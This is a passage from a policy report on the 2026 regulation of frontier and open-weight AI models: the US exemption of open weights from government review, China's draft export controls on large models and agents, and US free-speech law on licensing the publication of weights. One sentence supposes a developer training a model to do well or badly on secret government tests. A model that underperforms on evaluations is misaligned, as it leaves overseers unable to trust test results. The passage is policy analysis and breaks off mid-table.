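The White House does not appear to have explained the exemption publicly, but there are several likely reasons for it. Ramkumar presents it as part of an effort to make AI safe without slowing innovation, and a year earlier the AI Action Plan had promoted American open models as a strategic asset. Barry estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cybersecurity that autumn, so few, if any, would have qualified as state-of-the-art. The exemption would also remove an obstacle for smaller companies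 trying to catch up.

The objection is that the exemption applies to the models for which review before release matters most. If officials test a closed model and learn a month after launch that they missed a dangerous ability, the developer can still add a classifier, close suspicious accounts or switch the model off, as Anthropic did within hours in June. None of these measures works on copies of published weights, so the only useful time to examine an open model is before publication, and the government has made no arrangement to do that.

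How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind. McGuire guessed in June that they would reach the level of Mythos in early 2027. An American company that reaches that level can publish the weights without showing the model to anyone in government, while a competitor selling access to a similar model should expect a month of tests. BIS had accepted the same inconsistency in January 2025, when it exempted published weights from ECCN 4E091 "for now" and promised to keep watching.

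Nolan points out that the exemption also exempts from review the models that worry Washington most, the open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Removing it would make little difference for these models, because Chinese companies have little reason to submit unreleased models to American intelligence officials. American officials can download and test Chinese weights, but only after they are published.

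Some open-weight developers dislike being left out. They do not know whether they may submit a model voluntarily, and they fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Officials could easily address this complaint by allowing voluntary submissions, which would also let the government see some weights before publication.

### Arguments for and against informal review

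Informal review is fast. OpenAI went from a limited preview to a general release in under two weeks, whereas BIS took from May 2025 to November 2026 to repeal a rule it no longer wanted. Officials can also change their tests as models improve, without being tied to a fixed threshold such as 10^26 operations. Some secrecy may also be justified, because a developer that knew the exact tests might train its model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker might learn which abilities the government finds hardest to defend against.

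These arguments support classifying the tests, but not keeping the procedure secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from Americans for Prosperity, on the right, to the Center for American Progress, on the left. They accepted that the government might need to withhold some portions, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure of the review.

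Without a published standard, a developer cannot be sure in advance whether its model is covered, since the White House may read "state-of-the-art" differently. A developer that disagrees has no stated route of appeal. Outsiders cannot compare cases, so they cannot tell whether officials treat competitors alike. For example, Anthropic received a binding order while OpenAI received a request, which may reflect a real difference in risk or the government's long quarrel with Anthropic.

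A related complaint is that access to the text was unequal. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials previewed it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. Forlini's sources, however, reported that a variety of smaller companies attended the August meeting. Still, only the three largest laboratories are known to have commented on the draft, and they could plan their releases around it months before their competitors saw it.

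Officials can also exert influence through the choice of trusted partners. The Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to Trump, gives a hypothetical example in which the government approves the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, for early access to a new model before an election. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, but under the present arrangement the public might never find out if it did.

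Critics on the right have made similar complaints. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, who expected the result to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policy. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts, and it wants the same protections to apply to restrictions on open-weight models.

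### How developers and customers adapted

Developers made the best-documented changes. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted powerful models to approved partners, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. OpenAI's staged release was a clear change of plan, but Anthropic had already limited Mythos 5 to a few partners before the June order.

Claims about foreign customers are harder to assess. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the order taught other countries not to depend on American AI. They point out that the Chinese company Z.ai released the open model GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised it as available without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese company, promised "frontier capability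 without the risk of export controls".

Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three announcements responses to American policy. That may be true of the advertising, but training and testing a large model takes time, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 nearly ready before the order. The three developers also had something to promote, as did Palantir, an American defence contractor that urged customers to use open weights to "control their fate". None of these announcements shows that a customer cancelled a contract with Anthropic or moved its work elsewhere.

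Usage figures are better evidence of a turn to open models, but they do not show how much of it the order caused. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. Most of that growth must have come before the shutdown, and OpenRouter's users may not be typical because they already switch between models. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have also built national models on Qwen.

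Developers and customers could take several other precautions, though there is little public evidence of how many have. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality in June, it could have kept serving Americans, but it would have needed documents from a very large number of users, including the foreign employees of American companies. A foreign customer could ask for a refund or an older model if a supplier has to cut it off. It could also sign up a second supplier, which would help if an order targeted only one company. A second American supplier would help less if the government restricted several companies at once, as it nearly did in June, when Anthropic's two models and GPT-5.6 were all unavailable to the general public for several days.

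Hosting an open model gives the customer the most protection, because no foreign government can switch off a copy on the customer's own computers. It is expensive because the customer needs enough chips to hold most or all of the weights in fast memory, and the weights of Kimi K3 take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. A bank might be able to afford this, but a small firm would probably rent the computers from a cloud company. It would then depend on that company, although it could move the weights to another.

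### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed replacing the informal arrangement with a statute. The AI publication Transformer compared the three main proposals, none of which was law as of 4 December, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws, so California and New York could keep their own rules on guarding weights.

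For open weights, the most important question about the bills is whether the government would decide before publication. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest on this point because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. For open weights, this would amount to requiring a licence to publish, which the AI Diffusion Rule never did and which would raise constitutional questions.

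Representative Lori Trahan's bipartisan FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Its regulator could still block a dangerous model, but for an open-weight model this would help only if the evaluation came before release. Trahan's main concern is who holds the power. In August, she directly criticized the NSA's role under the executive order, arguing that oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted by Nolan).

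The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could examine a model long before the company decided whether to publish it or sell access. The government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. For open weights, this liability would revive the dispute over California's SB 1047 about who is responsible for copies that other people have altered.

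A regulator under any of these laws would have little influence over a Chinese company that publishes its weights from China. The sponsors also have little time, because they will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in mid-2027, those measures would not apply until about the end of 2028.

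## October 2026: China's draft export controls on large models

Unlike the United States, the Chinese government could stop Chinese companies from publishing their models' weights, and by the summer of 2026 it was considering new limits. On 16 October it published a draft list of AI technologies that companies would need a licence to export, or could not export at all. The draft covers the largest and most capable Chinese models. Foreigners could still use most of them online, and developers who publish their weights would get quick approval.

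### The consultations of June and July

In June, Chinese officials began discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks and the state planning agency took part. The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside the country.

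Reuters reported the talks on 7 July. According to a summary of the report by RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, officials had discussed restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open ones. They were also considering limits on funding for AI start-ups, and might make it an offence under the National Security Law of 2015 to steal or leak a company's model technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) says that officials met companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, and that the talks covered unreleased models, among other subjects. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the ministry was also consulting chip companies, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

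Cyberattacks were one concern. Anthropic's Mythos had worried Beijing, and by July the Chinese company Z.ai had a similar model, GLM-5.2, which RANE describes as almost as proficient as Mythos at finding software flaws. Because GLM-5.2 was an open model, anyone could use it against Chinese networks as easily as foreign ones.

The government also wanted to stop Chinese technology from leaving the country along with the company that owned it. Rong (2026), in the Nanfengchuang magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, traces the new policy partly to Manus, an AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out multi-step tasks). Its developer moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks and prohibited the purchase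 in April 2026. In August, Manus announced that it was independent again. An export list would let officials step in before such a sale instead of unwinding it afterwards.

Developers had reason to worry, because Chinese models had been winning foreign users with low prices and improving quality. Little of what they told officials is public. Two lawyers from the Beijing firm Dacheng, who took part in the discussions, told the state media account Yuyuan Tantian that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns and that officials had revised some AI entries to keep up with the industry. The account's article, *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, defends the policy and does not list the concerns. Developers kept releasing models during the talks. Moonshot published Kimi K3 and Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 at about the time of the Financial Times report, according to the Japanese company TIMEWELL.

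### A draft list and a duty already in force

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology jointly issued Announcement No. 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026), which proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export catalogue and invited comments until 15 November. Of these technologies, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine.

The catalogue lists technologies as either prohibited or restricted. Nobody may export a prohibited technology, but a company can apply for a licence to export a restricted one. The draft would add 14 prohibited technologies and 26 restricted ones. Each has a code, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its translation of the July 2025 catalogue. The draft's entry for advanced agents is 266505X. The first two digits give the year, 2026, the next two the industry and the last two the entry's place in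 the sequence. The X means "restricted", and prohibited technologies have a J instead.

A licence also matters for getting paid. In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of answers to journalists' questions, MOFCOM said that exporters of the listed solar technology must show their licence when they deal with banks, tax offices and customs. If the same applies to AI, a bank might hold up payment for weights that never pass through customs. This check would not work on weights that a developer gives away.

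*AI 企业出海（三）* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, describes a system parallel to the catalogue, under China's Export Control Law, for dual-use goods, technology and services. A company whose model is not in the catalogue may therefore still have to check the dual-use controls.

All of this concerns a proposal, but the ministries also imposed a registration duty that took effect on 16 October. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with MOFCOM before they export any technology on the draft list, and the duty extends to exports already under way. It applies in four situations:

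- a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling a patent;
- a company licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- the technology's owner, or whoever controls it, becomes a foreign entity;
- MOFCOM tells a company to register in some other case.

The company must identify itself and the recipient, and state the destination, technology, intended use and expected price. The announcement describes no approval step, so a company can apparently go ahead once it has registered. Leonhard Xu of the consultancy Sinolytics stressed that the duty took effect quickly and that export control usually does not mean a ban. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer, warned that it could affect investments and company sales as well as ordinary technology deals. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports both comments.

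On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. It is unclear whether the ministries have adopted, changed or dropped the list since the comment period ended.

### Which models the draft would restrict

The ministries put the technical limits in an annex. Rong and Yuyuan Tantian report the same three tests for large models, and Rong specifies that meeting any one of them is enough. A model's core technology would be restricted if

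- the computation reaches 10^26 operations,
- the model has at least two trillion parameters, or
- its capability ranks among the top ten in the world.

Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also gives the limit of two trillion parameters.

The first test uses the same number as the AI Diffusion Rule and on its own would probably cover few Chinese models. Epoch AI's estimate of the operations used to train Kimi K2.5 is about a seventeenth of the limit. The second test covers very large mixture-of-experts models, which take fewer operations to train than their size suggests, but a developer could stay below it by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters. The third test would cover such a model if it ranked high enough. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters and meets the ranking test, according to Rong.

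Separate rules apply based on a model's training data, regardless of its size. China's Data Security Law of 2021 defines core data as data that bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. "Important data" is a broader and less sensitive class. The draft would prohibit the export of large models that provide services after training on core data, and restrict the export of those trained on important data. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), which reproduces pages of the annex, confirms the prohibition. A small model for planning repairs to the power grid could therefore be barred from export while a much larger chatbot needed only a licence. Outsiders would struggle to check compliance, because nobody can reliably determine from a model's weights which documents it was trained on.

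For agents, the drafters chose measured performance instead of size. One test is whether an agent can break a job into at least 20 linked steps with 80 per cent accuracy and complete 90 per cent of them. Another is whether at least 60 agents can work together at a set speed and level of consistency. An agent that performs this well would be restricted, or prohibited if its developer made it specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The result depends heavily on the tasks tested, since an agent that completes 90 per cent of the steps in booking a trip might fail at half the steps in repairing a network.

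The draft would also prohibit the export of technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict the export of AI-assisted methods for finding software vulnerabilities. Further entries cover AI chip design and the fast connections between chips in large clusters.

### Which transactions count as exports

MOFCOM mainly asks whether restricted technology leaves China. The table shows how MOFCOM applied this test to restricted models in its answers.

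| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, an app, a website or online software | not an export of the model's technology |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | not an export of the model's technology |
| Installs the model locally abroad | an export that needs a licence |
| Installs the model on its own cloud abroad | an export that can receive automatic licensing |
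| Publishes the technology as open source in future | an export that can receive automatic licensing |
| Relies on technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | outside the controls |

A Chinese developer with a closed model of 2.5 trillion parameters could serve customers in Germany from servers in Hangzhou without a licence. If it put a copy on its own servers in Frankfurt to give faster answers, the weights would leave China and it would need a licence, but it could expect one almost as soon as it filed. If it gave the copy to a German cloud company, it would have to go through the ordinary licensing procedure.

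The treatment of lightweight versions fits less well with MOFCOM's main question, because a model that runs on a phone has to be stored there, so its weights do cross the border. Officials presumably assume that a version small enough for a phone has lost most of what made the original worth controlling. But distillation and quantisation can produce versions of almost any size, and MOFCOM did not explain how small a "lightweight" one must be. A company could try to describe a compressed copy for a foreign customer's workstation as "lightweight".

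MOFCOM and the US Commerce Department took opposite positions on remote access within four months. In June Lutnick required a licence before a foreigner could use Fable 5, although the weights stayed with Anthropic. MOFCOM left API access to restricted models outside its controls, similar to BIS's position on cloud services before June. The exemption protects Chinese developers' foreign income but does little about a danger MOFCOM cited when it explained the draft, because an attacker abroad can use a model through an API to look for flaws in a Chinese network. MOFCOM's answer mentions only restricted models, so it is unclear whether a company could sell foreigners online access to a prohibited one.

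### Kimi K3 under the draft

Moonshot's Kimi K3 has a reported 2.8 trillion parameters, above the two-trillion limit. Its size alone would make its technology restricted if Moonshot had kept the weights private.

K3 might not meet the test on operations. If it uses about 5.5 per cent of its parameters for each token, as DeepSeek-V3 did, and Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives 6 × (1.54 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13), or about 2.8 × 10^25 operations. That is just over a quarter of the 10^26 limit. To reach the limit with the same amount of text, K3 would have to use about 560 billion parameters for each token, a fifth of the total.

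K3 has a much better chance of being in the top ten if each developer gets only one place. If several versions of a developer's models can each take a place, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could fill most of the list by themselves.

But Moonshot published K3's weights in July, before the announcement, and the draft does not cover technology already in the public domain. A German cloud company can therefore download K3 and run it without Moonshot needing a licence. Rong reaches the same conclusion about the open versions of K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, and about DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than two trillion parameters, but it is not exempt because it is a closed model.

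Publishing K3's weights might not exempt everything Moonshot later does with the model from licensing. If Moonshot trained K3 further on a Malaysian bank's records and installed the result in the bank's own data centre, it would probably need a licence, because the new weights would never have been public and would still number 2.8 trillion. MOFCOM's announcement and answers mention no allowance for further training like the one in the AI Diffusion Rule. The bank could avoid the problem by downloading the public weights and training them itself.

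Unlike K3, a new open model would need an automatic licence, because MOFCOM treats publishing as an export and the exclusion covers only models already published. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered under the interim duty and then went ahead with open releases and licensing abroad. If this is right, companies were registering their open releases even before the new catalogue took effect, and the procedure took less than a week. The report names no models, cites no document and attributes the information to no official or company. Yuyuan Tantian is a state media account and may well have good access to the ministry, but it was also trying to convince readers that China was not closing itself off.

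### The ministry's reasons and the remaining doubts

MOFCOM presented the revision as routine, saying that it had updated the catalogue several times since 2001, that other major economies had controls of their own, and that the changes were not aimed at any country. It said it wanted to keep tools for cyberattacks away from hostile groups and to keep AI under human control. It described registration as a way to learn what companies wanted to export and to guard against possible risks. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who said that China used to depend on imported technology and now exports its own, so it has more to protect.

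Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, saw the draft as a sign that the trade truce with the United States was fragile, and warned that Washington might retaliate. The two governments had agreed only weeks earlier to cut tariffs and begin talks on AI. Unlike the AI Diffusion Rule, the draft does not sort countries into tiers. But MOFCOM promised easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China has promoted, for joint work on training, sharing technology and writing rules. A country's access to Chinese models would therefore depend partly on its relations with Beijing.

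Defenders of the draft emphasise its clarity. Yuyuan Tantian argues that companies no longer have to guess what regulators want, because the limits are numbers. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) likewise expects Chinese companies to face more clearly defined restrictions. The parameter limit is clear because developers can count parameters, but the top-ten test is much less clear because the published accounts of it do not identify a ranking.

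MOFCOM expects exporters to judge for themselves whether the registration duty covers their technology, so a company could choose a ranking that puts its model eleventh. It would have trouble defending that choice if its own advertisements called the model one of the world's best. A model's legal status could also change while the model stays the same. If a Chinese model ranks ninth when its developer starts negotiating with a customer in Brazil, and three better American models come out before they sign, the model drops to twelfth. The developer then no longer needs a licence, unless the model meets one of the other tests. MOFCOM may want this, since it has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, but it makes contracts hard to plan.

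Officials would keep much of their discretion. They can already require registration in cases the announcement does not describe by sending a notice. The Dacheng lawyers, who were otherwise satisfied with the draft, wanted clearer instructions on how to apply it. Automatic licensing also leaves room for judgement, because MOFCOM promised only that companies would "basically" be able to export as soon as they filed. Developers would have to file before publishing, which would give an official who wanted to keep an unusually dangerous model inside China a chance to act while the weights were still private.

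## Whether governments can restrict the publication of weights

China's draft treats publishing a model as an export. The United States has never required a licence to publish weights, and it is unsettled whether the Constitution would allow one. Americans argued about this more after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Within a day, K3 had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). By the end of the month, some American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

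### How published weights leave the export rules

Under the published exclusion, the EAR stop covering American weights once anyone may download them and pass them on. The developer doesn't have to file anything or wait for approval. If a company in Texas then copies the public file to a server in Shanghai, it is not exporting anything the EAR cover, although sanctions may still limit its dealings with particular people.

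Some releases are harder to classify. Meta's licence for its Llama models requires very large companies to ask for permission to use them, but others may download the weights and pass them on under the same terms, so the weights probably count as published. A developer that approves each downloader by hand and forbids redistribution has a weaker case for saying its weights are published. The wording also does not depend on who posts the file, so weights that a thief put on a public website would arguably fall outside the EAR too, although the thief might already have broken the law by sending them abroad.

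BIS has jurisdiction over American weights until they are posted, but no current provision requires the developer to get permission before posting them. The exclusion for published material is in a regulation rather than a statute, so BIS could amend it, and it has already made exceptions to it for firearm files and encryption software.

The firearm exception followed a dispute over the first 3D-printed gun. The State Department ordered its creator, Cody Wilson, to take the gun's files down (Blackman, 2020, *The Right to Code and Share Arms*). When BIS took over responsibility for such files in 2020, it kept control of files ready to load into a machine that makes a gun or its frame, even if they are on a public website. Weights resemble these files in that a machine can use them directly and people can hardly read them. An exception for weights above some level of ability would therefore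 have a precedent, though BIS would have to define that level.

In the 1990s an author needed a government licence to post strong encryption software where foreigners could download it. The Commerce Department relaxed this rule in January 2000, requiring notice instead of permission, partly to accommodate the "open source" approach to software development, as it explained in the Federal Register (2000). In 2011 BIS removed more published encryption software from the EAR. It reasoned that this had "no effect on export control policy" because anyone could already download the software, according to Mondaq (2011).

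Today published encryption source code is outside the EAR even if its author charges for commercial products built on it. The main remaining duty applies to code that uses "non-standard cryptography", broadly meaning methods that no recognised standards body has adopted or published. The code's author must email its internet address to BIS and a separate encryption coordinator.

BIS could adopt the same notification rule for weights. A developer would email the web address of the weights on the day of release or, more usefully, give a month's notice so that officials could test the model. Officials could then warn the developer or prepare defences, but they would need some other power to stop the release. The 2011 reasoning does not apply to a licence required before the first posting, because the public does not yet have the file.

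### Three court cases about computer code

Encryption authors won these freedoms partly by suing. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it, but officials told him he needed an arms-export licence. In *Bernstein*, a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him in May 1999 by two votes to one. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion and authors too little protection. The panel said it was not deciding whether object code was also speech.

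The appeals court ruling in *Bernstein*, which people often cite as having established that code is speech, is no longer binding. The court agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the opinion. The government then relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never produced a decision. A trial judge's earlier rulings for Bernstein still stand, but other courts need not follow them.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger*, decided in April 2000, another federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read. They also said the government could consider what the code did when run. They sent the case back to the trial court because the rules had changed. *Junger* still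 binds federal trial courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

In *Corley*, decided in New York in 2001, film studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of a magazine for hackers, for posting online a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. They sued under a copyright law against such tools. The appeals court held that both source code and object code could be speech. But it upheld an order against posting the program, because Congress had targeted what the program did, not any idea it conveyed. In 2024, the appeals court in Washington rejected another free-speech challenge to the same law in *Matthew Green v. DOJ*.

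The Supreme Court has not decided whether computer code as such is speech. *Junger* and *Corley* support a limited rule that code can be speech, but the government can often regulate what the code does. Open-source campaigners sometimes claim more than this for these cases. Neither case concerned a file that an optimisation algorithm had produced.

### Whether weights are speech

An essay in the online journal Lawfare makes the boldest argument for protection. It calls large language models "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, and concludes that courts should examine restrictions on them very strictly. It accepts that this is contestable and that lawmakers could still regulate AI systems. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) also relies on the public's right to receive information and on the right to editorial control. Developers make something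 like editorial choices when they select training text and teach a model how to answer. *Corley* also supports the argument for protection, since it protects code that hardly anyone can read.

On the other side, Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, whereas weights are mainly instructions for a machine. No programmer set a particular weight to 0.7 to communicate an idea. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, similarly conclude that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

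A developer might reply that weights deserve protection because they produce text. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) reject this too, arguing that a model has no intentions, so its answers are not speech and users have no free-speech right to receive them. This argument seems to overlook the interest readers have in what they read, whoever or whatever wrote it.

The argument that weights are functional is persuasive for ordinary users, who download weights to run them. It is weaker for researchers who study individual weights to learn how a model works and may need to publish altered weights to show a result. The fact that a machine set the numbers does not settle the question either, because a camera records every point of a photograph, and a photograph can still be expression.

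Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes an intermediate position. If ChatGPT answers that Paul was the best Beatle, the answer is hardly a message from OpenAI, since everyone there may disagree. But the article does not claim that weights and outputs have no First Amendment dimension. This is the most convincing of the three positions because it considers the government's reasons for regulating. Requiring a licence for models that can break into power grids targets a function, whereas refusing to license a model because it criticised the president would suppress a viewpoint, whether or not the file itself counts as speech.

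### Permission before publication

Requiring a licence to publish is a prior restraint, meaning the government stops publication in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints on speech are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a trial judge temporarily blocked a magazine article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after others published similar information. Officials who tried to block the release of an American model could lose in the same way if a Chinese developer published an equivalent one.

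Mark and Scher doubt that weights are speech, but they classify restrictions on open release and API access as administrative prior restraints. These views are compatible because a release usually includes code and documentation, which have a stronger claim to protection as speech.

Much would depend on how closely a court examined the government's reasons:

| Level of review | When it usually applies | What the government must show |
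|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | the rule targets speech for its content | a compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | the rule targets a function but also burdens speech | an important interest, and a burden not much greater than necessary |
| Rational basis | the rule burdens no protected speech | a legitimate purpose and a reasonable connection to it |

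A licence requirement for weights that pass a test of hacking ability would almost certainly survive rational basis review. Under intermediate scrutiny, the government would need evidence that holding back the weights reduced the danger, which would be hard to find if a foreign model with the same ability is free to download. Under strict scrutiny, it would also have to explain why notice or testing would not be enough.

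Courts review some disclosure duties less strictly. A Lawfare essay on AI transparency laws describes the *Zauderer* test, which permits the government to compel purely factual and uncontroversial statements if they reasonably serve a substantial government interest and are not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive this test. Courts use it mainly for commercial speech, so they may not apply it to every report about a model. Even so, a duty to notify BIS of a release would be much less likely to be struck down than a licence requirement.

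Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only "a narrow path" to regulating open weights. CDT (2024), a digital rights group, told NTIA that the First Amendment might require officials to tailor their policies on open models.

#### Safeguards for a licensing scheme

The main guide to a lawful licensing scheme is *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case. Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without submitting it to the state censors, who admitted that they would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It held that a censor must decide within a short, fixed time, and that to stop a film, the censor must go to court and prove that the law does not protect it. The courts must also decide promptly.

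Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections either way. This is prudent because if Congress left them out and a court later decided that weights were speech, it could strike down the whole scheme, perhaps just as officials were trying to stop a dangerous release.

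A licensing scheme for weights with the *Freedman* safeguards might start with BIS publishing its standard for refusing a licence. A developer would submit its model, and BIS would have 30 days to test it. If BIS did nothing in that time, the developer could publish. To block the release, BIS would have to ask a federal judge for an order, with evidence that the model is dangerous and that the danger is not already available elsewhere. The judge could examine classified tests in private but would have to rule within weeks.

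Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic had none of these features, and the company would have had to bring any lawsuit itself. Anthropic was not trying to publish its weights, but a similar letter to an open-weight developer would raise the constitutional question directly.

The safeguards fit films better than weights because showing a film while a film board appeals does little harm, but published weights cannot be recalled if the government wins its appeal. The scheme would therefore have to let an appeals court extend the ban briefly. The government could also argue that it needs fewer safeguards. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that officials issuing permits for events in a Chicago park did not have to follow *Freedman*, because the permit rules did not depend on what anyone planned to say. Officials could argue the same about a test of a model's hacking ability, but they would still need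 clear standards and a way for developers to challenge their decisions in court.

### The arguments for restriction and for openness

The security argument starts from the permanence of publication. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues that governments promoting open models have largely left the risks unaddressed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and decades-old flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. If an open model could do the same, attackers would get it on the same day as the people repairing the flaws. Since an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw, delaying publication by even a few months could help.

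R Street's *Model Panic* accepts that open models carry risks but questions whether restrictions reduce them. Restricting one supplier may control the capability itself, or it may only determine who can get it easily and who has to look elsewhere. Asking which of these a restriction would do is a good test of any proposal, and the answer changes over time. Restricting the first model to reach some dangerous level could delay wider access to that capability by several months, while restricting the fifth would mostly inconvenience its developer's customers.

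Supporters of openness also make arguments about research and competition. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July from technology companies, points to open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and many military and scientific systems. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that open systems are not inherently less secure, and that American rules penalising them would favour closed systems at home and leave leadership in open models to other countries. NVIDIA profits when more companies run their own models, because they need chips to do so, but the point about software still has merit. The comparison is weaker on safety, because developers can fix a flaw in open software with an update, but an update does not remove a dangerous ability from copies of a model that people already hold.

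Some people accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weights models to protect its business. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, replied that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. A ban on business use would not prevent that, since the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret for its army. In the headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), Techdirt went on to accuse the company of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good".

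Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, suggested in August 2025 that the administration opposed export controls on open weights, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). The administration later exempted open models from government review, which was consistent with that position.

#### National independence

Downloaded weights give smaller countries some independence from foreign suppliers, but a ministry that runs K3 also needs engineers and will soon need a newer model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's free models to the telecoms company Huawei's strategy: the developer gives away the weights, sells the products around them and profits from the resulting dependency.

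The supply of new models is also uncertain. In July the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) noted that China's Commerce Ministry had discussed options with developers that went as far as barring public release. After the October draft, CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* described a potential shift in Beijing's longtime support for open models and considered what it meant for countries seeking control over their own AI. The draft promised almost automatic licences for open releases, so these could continue, but a country that builds its public services on Chinese weights is relying on that policy to last.

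A compromise is to make weights less openly available the riskier the model is. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends such tiered release, along with investment in technical safeguards and in preparing society for misuse. A developer could then publish ordinary models freely but give the weights of a riskier one only to vetted laboratories at first. This keeps some of the benefit to research but increases the risk of theft.

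### Where a rule could reach a foreign model

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". For a model published in China, the United States can try applying them at four main points.

| Target | Possible rule | Likely effect on a Chinese open model |
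|---|---|---|
| Developer | licence or notice before posting | little, because the developer is outside American jurisdiction |
| Hosting site | remove the file and block new uploads | fewer casual downloads, but copies remain on foreign sites |
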